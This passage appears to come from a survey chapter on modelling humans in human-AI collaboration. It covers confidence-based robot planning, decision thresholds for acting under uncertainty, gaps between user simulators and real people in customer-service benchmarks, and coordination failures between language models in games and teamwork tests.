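An agent can sometimes detect that its human model is failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the number β from the Boltzmann model to do this. In the paper's example, a small drone shares a room with someone walking to a known place. The person steps around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. If β is fixed at a high value, the drone keeps predicting that the person will walk straight ahead, and may fly too close.

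In Fisac and colleagues' method, the drone treats β as unknown and updates its estimate after every step. Suppose β can only be 2 or 0, the drone initially assigns a 90% probability to 2, and a step towards the goal is expected to be worth 2 points more than a step to the side. The drone then predicts a sideways step with a probability of about 7%. If the person takes one, the probability that β is 2 drops to 24%, and the predicted probability of another sideways step rises to 38%. The drone now leaves room on that side, even though it has no explanation for the turn. The method also gives older observations less weight over time, so confidence can recover when the person becomes predictable again.

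*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that is learning what someone wants. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm down so that it will carry a cup close to the table, but none of the goals the robot considers involve height above the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner would shift its belief to whichever of those goals best explains the push. The robot in the paper instead estimates β together with the goal. If every goal explains the push badly, β is low for all of them, and the robot treats the push as weak evidence about any of them.

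This check won't catch a wrong explanation that fits the person's behavior well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input with the goals it knows even when the real goal is missing, and that this becomes more likely as the list of known goals grows. The storeroom agent has the same weakness. Someone who enjoyed the window would take the long route every day, so the agent would become more confident in its wrong explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as what the person does when the agent opens the corridor door instead.

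### How cautious should the agent be?

Too much caution can also stop an agent from doing its job. Fisac and colleagues' drone only accepts plans with at most a 1% chance of collision. If its predictions of where the person might go cover the whole room, it may find no acceptable route.

How sure an agent should be before it acts depends on what a mistake costs. If correct help gains g and wrong help loses c compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above

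c / (g + c).

For a Minecraft block, where the harm from a mistake and the benefit of correct help are both 1, the agent should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, it should wait until it is 95% sure. But this rule is only as reliable as the agent's probability estimate. The storeroom agent is more than 95% sure after three trips, so even the stricter threshold would delay its mistake by only a day or two.

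Doing nothing is therefore a serious option when the agent's model of the person is doubtful and mistakes are hard to undo. In the bandit experiments, a robot that pulled whatever arm the person asked for would have beaten the robot that ignored the person's learning for four of the five learners. In Minecraft, the agent that hardly built anything was harmless but useless. AssistanceZero could reasonably guess because a person can remove a wrong block in one action and the agent learns from the correction.

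## Do assistants built on language models have the same problem?

AssistanceZero practised with a simulated builder before it helped real ones. Developers of language-model assistants, such as those that handle returns or change flights, likewise often train and test them with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. The simulator's instructions describe what the user wants, but its own habits determine how much the user writes and what happens after the assistant makes a mistake. Those habits are an unwritten model of human behaviour. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, groups a simulated user's replies with webpages and terminal output as things for a model to predict. Carroll and colleagues' cloned cook was also part of the simulated environment during training.

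### A customer-service test, step by step

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service assistants, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task runs as follows:

1. The program loads a database of customers and orders or bookings. It gives the assistant the company's policies and tools for looking up and changing records.
2. The simulator receives a description of the customer's goal, which the assistant can't see, and writes the first message.
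3. The assistant replies or calls a tool, and the two continue until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result, and searches the assistant's messages for any information the customer needed. The assistant succeeds only if both checks pass.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. A person with the same task typed only a name and postcode, had to try again after an error, and took eight turns.

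### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

That comparison comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer, covering each of the 165 tasks three times, and compared them with 31 simulators. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate users. Those four didn't behave much like people either, so Zhou and colleagues think they had trouble following their instructions.

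| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain wording | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggests another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators tend to give all the details early, so the assistant seldom has to work out what is missing. This matters more than their politeness, which alone probably doesn't help the assistant much.

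GPT-5.1 also filled in the survey that people completed after each conversation. On a scale with three options, its ratings of how human-like the assistant seemed were 1.11 points higher than people's. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again. Its ratings of whether the assistant had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, although Zhou and colleagues call simulated feedback uniformly more positive.

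People also often disagreed with the automatic success check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't easily inspect the database. But the check can also fail a solution that a customer would accept.

The participants lived in the United States and were acting out a request instead of making their own. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which a participant seemed to play the role badly. When they tested this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The filter may have removed some of the difficult customers that simulators fail to represent, in which case the true gap is larger.

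### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the assistant and first changed only the model that simulated the customer. Across all retail tasks, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good assistants could therefore score nearly nine points apart if they were tested with different simulators.

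The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four of 18 selected tasks. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

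The kinds of error also varied. The assistant chose the right action but filled in the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% with the simulator. The simulator's rate is close to the average of the two groups, but about seven percentage points from each group's own rate.

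Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the assistant alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with the simulator. With people, most failures came from the user, who might misunderstand something or do only part of the task. A developer who studied only simulated failures would miss much of what goes wrong with people. However, the experiment may have caused some of these user errors, since a participant can misread a written goal in a way that a customer with a real problem would not.

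### Do simulators make assistants look better than they are?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that assistants built on language models usually have the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues report that their simulator overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups defined a hard task differently.

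Seshadri and colleagues ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, and chose three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100%. On the hardest tasks, all five simulated attempts had failed. Human success can't fall below 0%, so any success with a person on these tasks counts as an underestimate by the simulator. But suppose a task has a 30% chance of success with any customer. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so some such tasks will land in the hardest group by bad luck. New simulated attempts would probably have succeeded on some of them too.

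The same selection fixes the simulator's average at 50%, the midpoint of the six levels. People in the United States averaged 45.2%, so the simulator overestimated success by about five points overall. Its estimate was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks and grouped them by average success across all their simulators, so chance results from any one simulator had little effect on the groups. The studies also used different assistants, so their overall success rates aren't comparable. Both studies suggest that simulators overestimate assistants' success on average, by an amount that depends on who the real users are.

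### Making simulated users more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator, GPT-5-mini, behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, ask questions and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the assistant's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

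*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for better instructions automatically. A program writes several personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a sceptic who worries about privacy, and adds each one to the simulator's instructions. The customer's goal stays the same. After the simulated conversations, a language model edits the program to raise

w × human-likeness + (1 − w) × coverage,

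where w sets the balance between the two. A classifier estimates human-likeness from 19 features of the conversation, such as message length. Coverage falls when real conversations have no close simulated match, or when simulated conversations are unlike any real ones. Unlike most diversity scores in games, this one rewards a new habit only if it resembles something people do.

In a blind test, 16 readers judged the new simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% of the time, and the ordinary simulator 46.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the new simulator's messages read like human ones, but it doesn't show that an assistant would have the same success rate with these customers as with people.

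The researchers then trained two versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. One learned from successful conversations with the ordinary simulator and the other from an equal amount of data that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the version trained with personas succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other. It took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% against 18.6%) but needed more turns.

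The paper describes the higher success rate as a 23% improvement, which is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were divided about evenly, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The interface also gave participants their information bit by bit and suggested what they might say next. The new personas had prepared the assistant for customers who share details gradually, so the test may have favoured it.

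Other work has tested simulator-trained agents only with other simulators. In *MIMESIS* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 with a specially trained simulator during agent training raised agents' average score from 26.1 to 29.5 across nine unfamiliar simulated users, and scores improved with every one. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) looked for the kind of overfitting seen in self-play. Early in training, each of two agents outperformed the other when tested with its own training simulator, but this advantage later disappeared. The differences were small enough to be noise, and the researchers had trained each agent only once.

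### Does broad training prepare a model for strangers?

Language models can also fail to coordinate with a new partner, even though learning from text by an enormous number of people might have prepared them to work with almost anyone. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them in the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can secure 5 points by showing Bob the animal or try for more by signaling with a light. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light and treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. Pairs of different models often scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

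More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 32B, usually chose to show the animal, while several much stronger ones kept using the light. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed the animal about 5% of the time instead of 75%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

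Unlike the agents in the original zero-shot problem, language models can use the names of things. In a hint game where people rely on the meaning of words and on what a partner left unsaid, the models matched human scores and used the same strategies. Names can also lead partners to make different choices. In one version of the lever game, one lever gives a slightly higher reward and another has a big red arrow. When asked to write a program for both players, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six attempts, as many people might, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher reward.

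Hayler and colleagues also gave every model the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The instruction reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games. But in games where partners could build a code over several rounds, it made models keep choosing the safe option, much as off-belief learning would. A human partner also wouldn't have read the instruction.

### Language models in Hanabi and Overcooked

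In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from 2025 at Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. The researchers also tried one mixture of models. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams with one Grok player and the rest o4-mini scored in between, without the collapse seen when self-play agents play with strangers. Models that learned Hanabi from similar human writing may share more conventions than separately trained self-play agents, but one pairing is too little evidence to tell.

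In *DuoCook* (2026), five models that can read images completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders in kitchens like those in Overcooked. The same model controlled both cooks, so the test measures planning and gives little evidence of how well a model works with a stranger. Biswas and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol play in their salad kitchens with simulated partners, some of which adapted to it. None of these experiments paired a language model with a person.

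### Losing the thread with a partner

A model can also do a task well alone and still fail at it with a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden and had to agree on every move. Scores ranged from 0 for getting no closer to the goal to 1 for reaching it. Most models scored lower with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the lone model had to combine the same two incomplete maps.

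In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 described squares with pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The agents didn't notice the mismatch at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same either way. Self-play agents would have settled on one order during training, but these copies had to agree on one in conversation and didn't.

OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did better together when o3 spoke first, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened the conversation, it explained its coordinates and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the results of two weaker models. People usually speak first to an assistant, so an assistant that copies a vague opening may never check what the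 person means.

### A teammate who causes a problem

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when a partner behaves unexpectedly. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, medical cases and recorded negotiations. Each model does a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaves well, and finally in a team where one member causes a problem. That member might push for an unsafe shortcut, or become upset and stop sharing information. This member follows a branching script, and other language models judge which branch fits the tested model's last message.

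A model's score is based only on tasks it can solve alone, which helps separate poor teamwork from lack of ability. The table shows some of the 18 models at their default settings.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Normal team | Team with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 |
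| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1 | 39.4 |

With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon reached 82.2, the highest score. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted unsafe pressure in at least 93% of tests, but passed only 45% of those with an upset teammate. In negotiations with a pushy teammate, they asked what the teammate needed in 99% of runs, then accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. They reached the best joint deal in only 14%, though their deals still averaged 95% of the points available to the team. So in most of these failures, the models gave in after they had learned what they needed to know.

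A difficult teammate would lower a person's score too, so the model isn't the only cause of the drop. Only one pair of people found the best joint deal in 13 of the recorded negotiations behind the tasks, although each person was bargaining for their own points. The scripted teammate also has a limited set of replies, so it can't respond in ways its authors didn't foresee.

### Which lessons carry over from the games?

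Direct evidence shows that the warning about human proxies also applies to user simulators. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. kept the assistant fixed, changed only the customer, and found that testing with simulators mismeasures assistants. They did not test whether training with such simulators makes assistants fail. The 239 live chats address that question, but their result is too uncertain to settle it.

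The evidence for clashing conventions comes from models paired with other models. An assistant may clash with a person in the same way, for example over what "next Friday" means, but the person can ask what the assistant meant, which Hayler and colleagues' light game didn't allow.

The danger of inferring the wrong goal from someone's habits applies to assistants built on language models only by analogy. Each τ-bench task is a single conversation in which a customer with written instructions states a request, so it can't show whether an assistant would draw the wrong conclusion from months of someone's behaviour. An assistant that remembers its user would need tests over many sessions, with people whose habits and wishes change from one session to the next.
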